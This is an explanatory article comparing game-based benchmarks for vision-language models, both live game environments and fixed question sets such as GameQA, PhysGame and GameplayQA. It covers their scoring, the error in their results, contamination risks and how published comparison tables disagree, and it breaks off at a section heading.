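# Game benchmarks for vision-language models: live environments compared with fixed question sets

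## How a game becomes a test for a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images, and sometimes video, together with text, and produces text in reply. Chatbots that answer questions about photographs run on such models. Researchers have tested several VLMs on games, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the openly downloadable Qwen2.5-VL. A VLM's reply can be a number, a letter that picks one of eight options, or a command such as "press the left arrow key". A VLM can play a video game when other software passes its commands to the running game.

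AI researchers have worked with games since the 1950s. In the 2010s, they typically studied programs that learned simple arcade games by trial and error. A VLM has already had broad general training before it plays a game, and researchers mostly want to know how well that training transfers. To measure this, they build benchmarks, which are collections of tasks, each with a scoring rule, and run different models on them.

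Some game benchmarks are fixed question sets. They show the model a picture or clip from a game and ask a question with a known answer. The benchmark's software compares each answer with a stored key, and the model's answer does not affect the next question. This format, visual question answering (VQA), dates from 2015, long before it was used on games. Other benchmarks are live environments, which connect the model to the running game and let it make the moves, so each move changes what it sees next.

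### One board as a question

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a small walled warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled. The board below follows an example from *Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the code of 30 games to generate GameQA, a set of about 140,000 questions. The example gives the positions of the player, the box and the target. Showing the other inner squares as open floor is an assumption.

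```
# # # # #
# T . P #
# . B . #
# . . . #
# # # # #
```

P is the player, B the box, T the target and # a wall. Positions are (row, column), counted from 0 at the outer wall, so the player is at (1,3), the box at (2,2) and the target at (1,1).

One GameQA question, which Tong and colleagues pair with a different board, works here as it stands: if the player moves left, up, down, down, where is the player? To answer it, the model has to read the positions off the picture and then work through the moves in its head:

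1. Left takes the player to (1,2).
2. Up runs into the wall, and nothing moves.
3. Down takes the player to (2,2) and pushes the box ahead to (3,2).
4. Down again fails, because the box is now against the bottom wall and cannot give way.

The answer is (2,2), which also happens to be the answer on the original board. GameQA gives the model eight positions to choose from and awards a point for the right one.

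A model may write "x=2, y=3" where the answer key has "(2,3)", so Tong and colleagues have a second language model decide whether the two mean the same. They checked 300 of its decisions by hand and found no errors. The score is the share of correct answers, including lucky guesses. An earlier version of the paper, *Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), put the score from random guessing at 11.9% on the games used for training and 9.7% on the ten held back.

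### The same board as a game

The model now gets the same picture, the goal of pushing the box onto the target, and a request for one move. If it replies "down", the game moves the player to (2,3), redraws the board and sends the new picture. Next, "left" pushes the box to (2,1). "Down" and "left" then move the player to (3,1), below the box, and "up" pushes the box onto the target. This solution takes five moves, the fewest possible.

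*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 34 browser games. At each step the model gets a screenshot and returns an action, the game carries it out, and a scoring program checks the resulting state against the objective. This is a closed loop, because the result of each action feeds into the next decision. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally for language models in general. At round $t$ the model chooses an action $a_t$ based on the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, o_t)$ of its observations and actions so far, and the environment returns the next observation $o_{t+1}$. The episode, or complete run, ends when the model submits a final answer or uses up its budget. In a game, the model's goal is to maximize its total reward over the episode. A visual question answering (VQA) item is the shortest possible episode, with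 one observation and one action.

The two versions of the Sokoban task test different skills. Let $f$ be the rules of the game, so that the current board and a move determine the next board, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. In the question, the moves are given and the model has to apply $f$ four times. In play, the game applies $f$ and the model has to choose the moves. A model could be good at either without being good at the other. If a model predicts the effect of a single move correctly 95% of the time, it gets four in a row right about 81% of the time ($0.95^4$), and the question gives it no feedback when it makes a mistake. In play, the next picture shows the actual result of a misjudged move.

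Seeing the mistake does not always let the player undo it, though. The moves from the question (left, up, down, down) leave the box at (3,2), against the bottom wall. The player would have to stand inside that wall to push the box up again, so it can only slide along the bottom row. The target is in the top row, so the puzzle is lost after the third move. A model can answer the question by tracking positions, but a good player would look ahead before the third move and avoid it.

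How much the loop adds depends on the game. In Sokoban, the first picture shows everything that matters, so a model that reads it correctly could plan all five moves at once. Other tasks hide information the player needs. As an extreme case, Yue and colleagues wrote 46 riddles, each with a strange story and a secret explanation that the model has to uncover by asking yes-or-no questions. All six models they tested scored 0% without asking questions, and the best reached 30.4% with 20 rounds of questions. The 0% score is partly due to selection, because the designers kept only riddles that can't be solved from the story alone. Most video games fall somewhere between these riddles and Sokoban.

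A model may also misread the first picture. The conference slides for *Lmgame Bench*, a live benchmark that includes Sokoban, report that models struggle to understand boards from images alone, and that Gemini repeatedly misread the layout of simple ones. The benchmark therefore also supplies the board as text, either as a grid of characters much like the drawing above or as a list of objects and positions. This makes sense for testing planning, but a model that gets the board as text can do well without understanding much of the image. The conversion happens in the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools and turns its replies into game actions, so any score from live play reflects both the model and its harness.

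### Scoring an episode

Our board has one box, so an attempt either succeeds or fails. Longer games need a finer measure. Ouyang and colleagues report both a success rate and a progress score between 0 and 1, which gives partial credit for an incomplete run. They use state-checked scoring, computing both figures from the game's internal variables. For Sokoban, a program would look up the box's position and compare it with the target's.

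Commercial games rarely expose their variables. *GameVerse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests VLMs on 15 games and uses the game's own score or result for eight of them. For the other seven, which include *Red Dead Redemption 2*, a strong VLM watches an expert's video and lists the milestones, and people check the lists. A second VLM then acts as the judge, watching a recording of the tested model's play and counting the milestones it reached, so the judge's mistakes affect the score.

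Luck matters less in these games than in a multiple-choice test. An agent that acted at random scored zero in ten of the 15 games, but 26.3 out of 100 at tic-tac-toe and 21.3 in a maze. A few points in a live game may therefore mean more than a few points on a question set, where guessing earns about ten.

Question sets can test a model many more times than live games can. GameQA's test set has about 500 questions for each game. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 500}$, or 2.2 percentage points (somewhat more in practice, since many of the questions share a template). By contrast, Zhang and colleagues allow between three and ten attempts per game, and one round of *Red Dead Redemption 2* takes a person about two hours. On the maze, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 80.3 over ten attempts, with a spread of plus or minus 45.4. With a spread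 that large, a ten-point gap between two models would mean little.

People who build live benchmarks often argue that question sets become less useful over time, because models reach the top of the scale or because the questions and answers leak into the training text for later models (contamination). Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both make this argument. The concern is fair, but live play does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues take their expert walkthroughs from videos that anyone can find online, so a new model's training data may well include advice on those same games. A newly generated Sokoban board avoids the problem, whether the model has to answer questions about it or solve it.

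### Four design features

Benchmarks in this field differ in four properties, and the Sokoban board is enough to explain them all. In the 2025 version of their paper, Tong and colleagues use versions of all four to compare GameQA with earlier datasets.

The table has no column for whether the model can act, but its column for the number of questions lists live benchmarks as "Env.", short for environment.

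A GameQA item stores **annotated reasoning steps** along with the answer (2,2). The steps follow the player from square to square, much like the numbered list above. A teacher or a training program can use them to find where a model went wrong, but they don't affect the score. Live play has no natural equivalent, because a puzzle can have several good solutions. On this board, a seven-move route that pushes the box up and then left also works.

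**Whether scenes are three-dimensional.** A benchmark gets a tick if at least one of its games has 3D scenes, but those games can make very different demands. In GameQA's 3D Reconstruction game, the model looks at a still picture of stacked cubes and answers questions such as how many more cubes are needed to match two given outlines. Other games require the model to find its way through a 3D world as the view turns at every step.

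**Whether new items can be made automatically.** Tong and colleagues call this "scalable", meaning that producing more data needs no human annotation. A Sokoban program can place the player, box and walls at random, pick some moves, run them and record the answer. The table marks live benchmarks "N/A" for this property, but it applies to them too, since the same program could give the random board to a model to solve. A live benchmark with an endless supply of new levels differs a good deal from one with a fixed list of famous games.

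The next table gives the marks for the five game benchmarks that appear in both versions of the paper. ING-VP is a set of easy visual games, BALROG covers six games with a text track and a vision track, VideoGameBench uses popular video games, and VCBench uses questions about program-generated videos. The last column appears only in the 2026 version.

| Benchmark | Form | Games | Annotated reasoning | 3D scene | Adjustable difficulty |
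|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ING-VP | Live environment | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| BALROG | Live environment | 6 | No | No | No |
| VideoGameBench | Live environment | 23 | No | Yes | No |
| VCBench | 3,000 questions | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| GameQA | 140,000 questions | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2025 version has a sixth game row, for PhysGame, a set of 175,000 questions built from gameplay videos. It also has a "verifiable" column, meaning that the final result or answer is of a type that can be checked, such as multiple choice. Tong and colleagues mark their own GameQA and all three live environments as verifiable.

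The version of the table in the 2026 ICLR paper omits the PhysGame row and the columns for size, scalability and verifiability, and adds a column for adjustable difficulty, for instance through a larger grid. Without the size column and its "Env." entry, the table no longer distinguishes benchmarks that a model plays from those made up of questions. The 2026 paper is mainly about training, and the table now supports that focus by showing that GameQA is the only one of the five game benchmarks with a training set.

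### Why published comparisons disagree

Researchers who present a new benchmark nearly always include a table of this kind, and they choose the columns, which predictably favor their own benchmark. In the 2026 table by Tong and colleagues, GameQA is the only row with a tick in every column. Ouyang and colleagues compare GameWorld with eleven other benchmarks, and only GameWorld has every tick. Zhang and colleagues have columns for whether a model gets to study its failures and retry, and for whether it can act through both high-level commands and raw mouse and keyboard input. GameVerse is the only benchmark with either feature. Such tables are useful for finding out what a benchmark contains, but they are close to worthless as rankings.

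They also contradict one another on the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark and property | Tong and colleagues (2025) | Zhang and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGameBench: number of games | 23 | 10 | 23 |
| VideoGameBench: type of scene | Some 3D | 2D | No column |
| VideoGameBench: verifiable | Yes | No column | No |
| GameQA: verifiable | Yes | Not listed | No |
| BALROG: verifiable | Yes | No column | Yes |

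The row on scenes is the easiest to explain. Tong and colleagues tick the box if any game in the collection is 3D, while Zhang and colleagues give the whole collection one label, "2D Retro Arcade", so both can be right.

Ouyang and colleagues sort benchmarks into static and interactive, the same division as between fixed question sets and live environments. They class GameQA as static and give it a cross for verifiable evaluation, by which they mean that a program reads the outcome from the state of the game, without guessing from screenshots or using a model as judge. The cross is defensible on that definition, because GameQA has no running game at test time and a language model marks the answers. But the key to each GameQA question also comes from game code, which ran the moves in advance, and the marker only has to decide whether two short answers match, so Tong and colleagues also have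 good grounds for their tick. VideoGameQA, the other question set in the static group, gets the same cross, which suggests that the column was designed with running games in mind.

Even a single table can apply a standard inconsistently. Ouyang and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely on model judges, and give GameVerse a cross. Yet they give a tick to FlashAdventure, a set of 34 browser adventure games, while noting beside it that a computer-using agent acts as the judge. They also say GameQA is not "vision-centric", although its questions come with pictures. This may be because the question texts are long, at about 270 words on average, but that is a guess.

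Whether PhysGame counts as scalable depends on what the word means. Tong and colleagues mark it as not scalable because, in their view, people have to label the videos at high cost. *Order from Chaos* (2026), which presents a dataset under the same name, describes it as "highly scalable", on the grounds that game footage is abundant online and that looking for glitches cuts the cost of annotation. PhysGame is not scalable if the word means that no person is needed, but it arguably is if the dataset only has to be able to grow at a reasonable cost.

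Two competing teams, Zhang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, class BALROG and *Lmgame Bench* as benchmarks that rely mainly on text. Their agreement makes the classification more trustworthy, and the *Lmgame Bench* slides support it by showing game boards typed out as characters. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a model sees, even though both are live environments.

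## Question sets written by people from game images and video

Commercial games can be recorded without access to their code, so researchers testing VLMs on modern 3D games often start from screenshots and videos. People then write the questions or correct a model's drafts. *PhysGame* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can identify what is physically impossible in a clip. *VideoGameQA-Bench* (Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues, 2025) gives models a studio tester's tasks, such as spotting a bug and writing a report on it. *GameplayQA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers who did what, and when, in fast 3D footage. *Game Ground Bench*, or GGBench (Qi, Li and colleagues), requires the model to draw a box around the right object on the screen.

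| Set | Material | Who labels | Answer format | Best model score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysGame | 880 glitch videos, mostly from Reddit | Expert annotators | One of four options | 59.5% (PhysVLM, December 2024) | None listed |
| VideoGameQA-Bench | 3,436 images and clips from over 800 games and nine synthetic scenes | The researchers, with model drafts for two tasks | A filled-in form, sometimes with a short report | 51.0% (GPT-4.1, May 2025) | None listed |
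| GameplayQA | 100 videos from nine games | Graduate students correcting model drafts | Multiple choice, including true/false | 71.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2026) | 80.5% |
| GGBench | 1,335 screenshots from 104 games | Trained annotators | A box on the screenshot | 45.9% (Game-R1-7B, 2026) | None listed |

### Finding faults in finished games

A glitch is a bug that shows on screen. In one PhysGame clip, a motorcycle hits a car and the car flips high into the air. GPT-4o missed this glitch, and its answer was that the motorcycle kept its speed too well in city streets.

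Cao and colleagues took most of their clips from a Reddit forum where players post glitches. For each clip, annotators wrote one correct option that covers every glitch in it and three wrong options about things the clip shows. For example, one clip contains a car and a shadow, and a wrong option describes the car as casting no shadow. A model can't rule out that option only by listing the objects in the clip. All four options are about the same length.

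GPT-4o scored 56.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55.2%, and PhysVLM, trained partly on 140,057 question-and-answer pairs about other clips, scored 59.5%. Guessing would score 25%. With 880 questions, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the three models are hard to rank.

*Order from Chaos*, by most of the same researchers, renames the 880-question test GameBench and uses "PhysGame" for the 140,057 training pairs. Tong and colleagues' figure of 175,000 questions for PhysGame probably combines the test, the training pairs and another 34,358 pairs that were used to train PhysVLM to prefer good answers to bad ones. GPT-4o's 56.1% is still the best score in the 2026 paper, but this is weak evidence about current models because the newest ones in its table date from early 2025.

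The same researchers sorted errors by three leading models on 100 test cases. They attributed about 80% to lack of knowledge and 4–7% to perception. Lack of knowledge meant that the model recognized the objects and actions but misjudged the glitch. The two categories are hard to separate, though. If a model names the car and the motorcycle correctly but misses the moment of the flip, its error could fit either one.

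Taesiri and colleagues found more trouble with plain seeing. They split the work of testing a game into nine tasks, with 4,786 questions in all:

| Task | Images or clips | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check details of a scene | 100 | 53.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Read menus and dashboards | 100 | 40.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Compare two versions of a scene | 250 | 45.2% | o4-mini |
| Detect glitches in images | 1,000 | 82.8% | GPT-4o |
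| Detect objects that pass through each other | 686 | 87.8% | GPT-4.1 |
| Report a bug from an image | 100 | 54.0% | GPT-4o |
| Detect glitches in videos | 1,000 | 78.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Find when a glitch starts, within five seconds | 100 | 36.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Report a bug from a video | 100 | 52.0% | GPT-4o |

Some of the low scores come from strict marking. In one example on the *VideoGameQA-Bench* project page, the model has to fill in eight fields about a room with a birdcage, such as the number of birds inside and whether the cage door is open. Scores on the first two tasks are based on 100 images and are all whole percentages, so a model apparently gets the point for an image only if every field is right. A model that filled in each field correctly 92% of the time would get all eight right for only about half of the images ($0.92^8 \approx 0.51$). Taesiri and colleagues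 conclude that models perform poorly on fine details, but a model that scores 53% could still be fairly accurate on each detail.

In the comparison task, the model sees two versions of a scene and a list of permitted changes, such as different weather, and has to pass or fail the new version. All 16 models scored below 50%, which is what random guessing would get if the verdict alone decides the mark. They kept missing changes, including objects that had vanished from the foreground, and this would push scores below 50% if most of the pairs contain a real fault. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from September 2026, still gives 45.2% as the best reported result. Much stronger models have appeared since o4-mini, so this figure probably understates what current models can do.

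Bug reports need a model to grade them. OpenAI's o3 compared each report with a short description written by a person, and Taesiri and colleagues estimate that about 5% of its judgments were wrong, often because it required exact wording.

The glitch-detection scores look less impressive when compared with those of a model that gives the same answer every time. Gemma 3 called nearly every image a glitch and scored 46.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick called nearly every image clean and scored 53.2%. So about half of the images contain a glitch, far more than in ordinary play. Suppose one frame in a hundred has a glitch, and a model is right on 83% of both glitchy and clean frames. In 1,000 frames, it would catch about eight of the ten glitches and raise about 168 false alarms. Taesiri and colleagues warn that false alarms on this scale could overwhelm human testers.

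In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026), including two co-authors from the game publisher Electronic Arts, asked a VLM whether each of 19,738 frames from 41 hours of industrial test footage contained a bug. With a single prompt, their baseline, the model's accuracy was 0.72 and its precision 0.50, meaning that half of its alarms were real. Because true and false alarms were equally frequent, there were as many errors (false alarms plus missed bugs) as buggy frames (true alarms plus missed bugs). About 28% of the frames therefore had bugs, and a program that always answered "no bug" would also have had an accuracy of about 0.72.

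### From footage to questions

Faults in games are rare and easy to ask about. Wang and colleagues wanted questions about everything that happens in ordinary play, which take more steps to produce. Their nine games include *Minecraft*, *Elden Ring* and *Counter-Strike 2*. For three of them, they used synchronized recordings by several players in the same match, so that they could ask, for example, what one player did while another was reloading.

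1. **Drafting.** Gemini 3 Pro watched the clips and wrote 3,632 labels with start and end times. The labels cover the actions and states of the player who made the recording, those of other characters, and the objects and events around them. The model also wrote 1,678 false descriptions to serve as wrong options.
2. **Correction.** Four graduate students compared the drafts with the video. They deleted 31.1% of the labels, edited 42.7% and left 26.2% alone, and they added labels for events that the model had missed. Another annotator then reviewed everything and adjusted about 12%. This left 2,709 labels for 37 minutes of footage, or 1.22 per second.
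3. **Assembly.** A program put the labels into templates such as "When the player was reloading, what action did the teammate perform?" Each wrong option represents a known kind of mistake. It may describe something that never happened, something that happened at another time, or something that another character did. The program produced 399,214 candidates, and the team kept about 4,000 to balance the question types.
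4. **Filtering.** Gemini 3 Flash tried each question three times without the video, and the team removed the questions that it consistently got right.
5. **Checking.** People reviewed a sample of 120 questions and flagged 8% as faulty, for example because two options were too similar.

The final set has 2,365 questions, so about 1,600 of the 4,000 were removed, probably most of them at the filter. If 8% of the remaining questions are also faulty, nearly 190 have doubtful answer keys.

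Each wrong option represents a kind of mistake, so Wang and colleagues can see which mistakes models make. Models seldom chose events that never happened, and more often chose events from the wrong moment or from another player's video. They did worst on fast shooters, perhaps partly because most of them received one frame per second, up to 32 frames, while the footage has more than one labeled event or state per second. The Gemini models, which received the whole video, ranked first and second. A question set doesn't need a harness to carry out moves, but evaluators still have to decide what input each model receives.

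The human score of 80.5% probably comes from the 120 sampled questions, since scores for single question types include 57.1% and 62.5%, which match four right out of seven and five out of eight. Its standard error would then be about 3.6 points. The nine-point gap between the best model and humans is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

### Questions a model can answer without looking

If a question about a gunfight had the options "reloaded a rifle", "planted a tree", "rode a horse" and "opened an umbrella", a language model would pick the first without any video. If 40% of a set's questions were like this and the model guessed the rest from four options, it would score 55% without the videos ($0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25$), about what GPT-4o scored on PhysGame with them. Unless such questions were filtered out, or models were at least tested without the video, nobody could tell whether such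 a score came from seeing or from guessing. Guessable questions could also reverse a ranking, because a model with weak vision and a good sense of what usually happens in games might beat one with better vision.

Cao and colleagues dropped the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly from the text alone, which kept its text-only accuracy below 25%. But blind guessing gets a quarter of sound questions right, so a filter based on one attempt also removes good questions. GPT-4o's first guess is usually wrong on the questions that remain, which puts it at a slight disadvantage when it is unsure of the video. Wang and colleagues used three attempts instead of one. If they removed a question only when all three answers were correct, pure guessing would remove only one sound question in 64, though a model's repeated answers are rarely independent and the real loss is probably higher.

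VideoGameQA-Bench needs no such filter for glitch detection. The instructions are the same for every image, so the text gives nothing away.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether their filter had worked, using GPT-5 mini, a model from a different company than the one that did the filtering. These are its scores with less and less of the video:

| What GPT-5 mini received | Score |
|---|---|
| The frames in order | 62.7% |
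| The same frames, shuffled | 54.8% |
| One random frame | 41.7% |
| The question text only | 29.4% |

The last figure is close to the score from guessing, which is a little over 25% because some questions are true/false. So the other 33 points come from the video. But about three quarters of that gain remains when the frames are out of order, and a single frame gives more than a third of it. Much of GameplayQA therefore tests whether a model can recognize what is in the pictures, and a smaller part tests whether it can follow a sequence of events.

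### What a recording can and cannot test

This kind of benchmark can test recognition in games whose internals researchers can't access. It can include questions about *Cyberpunk 2077*, for example, without anyone installing the game or writing a program to read its state. Every model gets the same questions, and two people grading the same multiple-choice answers will nearly always agree. Once the questions are written, testing a model costs little. GameplayQA has 2,365 questions, so the standard error of a model's score is only about one percentage point.

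Of these question sets, GGBench comes closest to testing action, because it asks models to locate objects, which a player must do before clicking on them. Annotators wrote requests that need some knowledge of the game. One request, for a racing game, is to find the nearest Ferrari, which Qi and colleagues say the model should work out from the race rankings on screen. The model's box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box is more than half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size therefore fails if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. This is stricter than play, where a mouse click only has to land somewhere on the target.

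Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3% on GGBench. Game-R1-7B, a small open model that Qi and colleagues tuned on 500 images, scored 45.9%, a difference of about one standard error. They say the work is limited by its use of still screenshots and by the model only being able to return a box.

None of the four sets tests how well a model chooses moves. Wang and colleagues left out questions such as "What is the best action to take at this moment?" because writing the answer key would require estimating how well each possible action would turn out, and a video shows the result of only one. Their set does include questions about why a player did something, but these are more subjective and sometimes have several defensible answers. People scored only 57.1% on them.

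GameplayQA also can't test whether a model can recover from its own mistakes, because the model only watches someone else's play. Streamers and walkthrough makers are mostly competent, so their footage probably shows few of the bad positions that weak players get into, such as a Sokoban box stuck against the wrong wall.

### Labor and public answer keys

Labeling a 30-second clip for GameplayQA took 25 to 35 minutes. At that rate, the 37 minutes of footage took roughly 31 to 43 hours. Templates then turn the labels into hundreds of thousands of possible questions, and one wrong timestamp can spoil every question that uses it. GameQA avoids this work by generating its questions from game code, but it needs games whose code the researchers control. Skipping human review is risky, since most converted items in AgentVQA, another question set, failed it.

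Using models to draft questions and labels saves some labor but may bias the results toward related models. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the GameplayQA labels, and Gemini models took the top two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions for the first two VideoGameQA-Bench tasks and then scored highest on both. It also preselected the GGBench screenshots and beat every other commercial model on that benchmark. Gemini models may be better at this kind of task, and the GameplayQA filter works against them by removing questions that a Gemini model can guess. But a draft that a person leaves unchanged keeps the Gemini model's description of the scene, which a related model may match more easily. Drafts from two unrelated models would help distinguish these explanations.

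The other long-term problem is that the questions are public. Taesiri and colleagues put their data online, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *VideoGameQA-Bench* page also gives right-or-wrong results for 17 models on 2,200 items. These results alone can reveal the answers to yes-or-no questions. Gemma 3 labeled nearly every image a glitch, so a list of the images it got right would nearly match the answer key.

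PhysGame's source material can also leak answers, because players give their Reddit clips titles that hint at the glitch. *Order from Chaos* reports a manual check of training pairs written by GPT-4o, in which 91% were accurate when GPT-4o had the title and 64% when it didn't. The researchers kept their test clips out of their own training set, but a later model may have trained on a clip together with its title, and would then need less understanding of physics to answer.

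Nothing in these papers shows that a model has been trained on the answers. Repeating the text-only test with every new model would be an easy partial check, since the original filters removed only the questions that GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Flash could guess at the time. If a new model scored 50% on GameplayQA without the videos, it would have either trained on the answer key or become much better at guessing, and its score with the videos would be hard to trust either way. The check would miss a model that recalls the answer only when given the clip. New footage would catch that, but labeling it takes about an hour per minute of video.

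## Question sets generated from game code

A game's code stores where every piece is and computes what each move does, so a program that reuses the code can generate questions and answers about the game without anyone labeling images. Such a program generated the Sokoban question about moving left, up, down and down. Tong and colleagues call their method Code2Logic and used it to build all of GameQA.

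### From a game to a question

1. **Game code.** A language model writes the game. Sokoban is simple enough for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 to write from a one-line request. Its central part is a function called `move`, which takes a direction and works out whether the player walks, pushes a box or runs into something. People then run the game and send any faults back to the model. For some games, including *Spider Solitaire* and *Space Invaders*, the team gave the model open-source code to adapt.
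2. **Templates.** People write a question with blanks in it, such as "If the player makes these moves: ___, where will player end up?", and a worked solution with matching blanks. A language model helps refine both.
3. **Data engine.** The model writes a second program that reuses the game's code. This program sets up a random board, picks random moves, runs each one through `move`, records where the player ends up, and fills in the blanks.

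The paper prints one finished Sokoban question. The player starts at (2,3), the moves are left, up, down, down, and the eight options cover every square from (1,1) to (3,2). The stored solution reads:

- Player position: (2,3)
- Move 1, left: from (2,3) to (2,2)
- Move 2, up: from (2,2) to (1,2)
- (two moves that the paper abbreviates)
- Final position: (2,2), option 5

Only one version of the missing lines fits. The third move takes the player back down to (2,2), which is free because the player has just left it. The fourth would lead to (3,2), but the player finishes at (2,2), so a wall or a stuck box must be in the way. In the engine, `move` handles these collisions. Another Sokoban example in the paper shows a blocked move as "Move 1 - Up: Failed". In that example, the player starts at (1,3), makes five moves and ends at (1,3), so a model that ignored the moves and named the starting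 square would be marked correct.

Because the answers come from code, one bug could spoil every question from a template, whereas a human labeler's mistake usually spoils only a few. But people can find the bug by checking a handful of samples, and they only have to fix it once. Students inspected the first samples for each game, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read samples to check that the questions made sense.

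The main steps took 4 to 12 hours per game, averaging 7.5. That is about 225 hours for 30 games, or roughly six seconds of work per question. Most workers were undergraduates with little experience, and each handled about two games.

### What GameQA contains

The set has 30 games and 158 tasks, where a task means all the questions from one game that share a template. It includes 126,760 training questions and 15,047 test questions. About 70% of the test questions are multiple choice, with seven options on average, and the rest ask for a short answer such as a number or a pair of coordinates.

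Tong and colleagues sort the tasks into three types:

| Type | What the model has to do | Sokoban example |
|---|---|---|
| Target perception | Read the picture | Where is the box? |
| State prediction | Work out the result of given moves | Where does the player end up? |
| Strategy optimization | Find the best moves | What is the minimum number of moves to solve the puzzle? |

The category names can be misleading. One Sokoban template in the strategy category asks for the player's shortest walk between two squares, with the boxes treated as walls. No box moves, so the task amounts to solving a small maze.

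GameQA rates the difficulty of the question and the picture separately, each on three levels. In *3D Reconstruction*, for example, a picture is easy if the shape has three to five cubes and hard if it has 11 to 15. Separate ratings can show which kind of difficulty lowers a model's score. On the 20 games that also supply the training questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell about ten points between the easiest and hardest level of either scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 59.3% to 36.7% as the questions got harder, but only from 55.5% to 43.8% as the pictures did.

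The other ten games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and Snake, appear only in the test, so they are held out for a model that Tong and colleagues trained. The split matters little for a commercial model, whose general training has surely included a great deal about Sudoku.

GameQA also includes only games that a single still picture can represent. It presents *Space Invaders* as a series of still scenes, so it does not test timing or the ability to follow moving objects.

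### The worked solutions and the score

GameQA's annotated reasoning steps come from the data engine's record of what happened, written into a template. These solutions average 145 words in the test set and originally averaged 107 in the training set. Tong and colleagues worried that a model would overfit to such repetitive text, so they had InternVL2.5-78B rewrite the training solutions, which raised their average to 301 words. InternVL2.5-78B received only the text, without the image, although its instructions told it to begin each solution by promising to analyze the image carefully. Automatic filters removed samples with wrong answers, unsuitable lengths or heavy repetition, and people checked a random subset. A rewritten solution with a wrong intermediate step but a correct final answer could still have passed.

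These steps affect neither the score nor the reward in the main training runs. The grading model's instructions say that the reasoning "does not need to be considered too much".

Suppose two models answer the printed Sokoban question and write down the player's position as they go. Model A misreads the starting square but crosses only open squares, and model B overlooks the obstacle at (3,2).

| | Start | Left | Up | Down | Down | Point for the answer | Positions right |
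|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | (2,3) | (2,2) | (1,2) | (2,2) | (2,2) | | |
| Model A | (1,3) | (1,2) | (1,2) | (2,2) | (2,2) | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Model B | (2,3) | (2,2) | (1,2) | (2,2) | (3,2) | 0 | 4 of 5 |

Model A gets the point because the top wall stops its upward move, which happens to cancel its mistake, while Model B reads the board almost perfectly and gets nothing. Such accidents partly average out over 500 questions per game, but the score still doesn't separate errors in seeing from errors in reasoning. To tell them apart for one small model, InternVL2.5-8B, Tong and colleagues read 650 of its answers by hand and sorted the errors into seeing, reasoning, or both. In one of their examples from GPT-4o, the model counted three Minesweeper flags instead of two, subtracted correctly, and was off by one. In another, it was asked for the minimum number of moves in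 a hard Sokoban puzzle and answered 29 with no working, when the right number was 27.

### Marking the steps

A program can mark a model's intermediate steps only if it can read them and has a correct value for each. GameQA already has these values for its state-prediction questions, because the game engine records every position. The designers would also have to decide how to treat later errors caused by an earlier one, since one early mistake can make every later position wrong.

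Strategy questions are harder to mark this way. In a three-by-three room with a box in the middle, for example, there are two shortest routes from the top right corner to the bottom left, one on each side of the box. A marker that compared the model's steps with a single stored route would mark the other route wrong, so the program would have to replay the model's moves and check that they work.

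A benchmark from 2024 does mark steps, and it does so during live play. Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *GAMEBoT*, had 17 language models play eight games against one another. They split each decision into two or three smaller problems that have only one right answer, which avoids the trouble with alternative solutions. In *Surround*, where each player steers a growing line and tries not to crash, the model has to:

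1. read the four squares next to its position,
2. list the moves that are possible,
3. say whether those moves lead to a safe path of at least ten empty squares.

The model writes each result after a fixed label, and a program computes the correct result and compares the two. Each model gets a score from 0 to 1 for its intermediate answers and another from −1 to 1 for its wins and losses.

The two scores mostly agree when averaged over all eight games, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 17 models (calculated from the published table). They can differ widely in single games. In Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 for its intermediate answers, the best of any model, but only 0.12 for results, while GPT-4o scored 0.92 and 0.45. Lin and colleagues watched the recordings and found that Claude predicted the ball's position correctly but kept trying to center the paddle on it. Because the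 game skips frames, the paddle often couldn't stop at the exact center, so it wavered back and forth and sometimes missed. Someone who saw only the win rate could have concluded that the model couldn't track the ball.

Marking the steps changes how a model plays, though, because the prompts that ask for answers to the smaller problems teach strategy and make models play better. GPT-4o with these prompts beat GPT-4o without any reasoning prompt in 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe. Lin and colleagues also found that strict step-by-step instructions can hold back models trained to reason, so they gave those models looser ones. GAMEBoT presents every game as text, even Pong, so its intermediate scores don't measure whether a model reads a picture correctly, which is the first thing one would want to know about a VLM.

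### How far to trust the answer check

The language model that marks GameQA's answers made no errors in the 300 decisions that people checked. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so its true error rate is probably below 1%.

However, Tong and colleagues report this check for the training reward, where a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked the answers. A 72-billion-parameter version marked the test answers, under slightly different instructions. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at comparing two short answers, but the check is only indirect evidence that the test scores are accurate. Even a 1% error rate would affect about 150 of the 15,047 test questions, far too few to explain the gaps between models.

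### People and models

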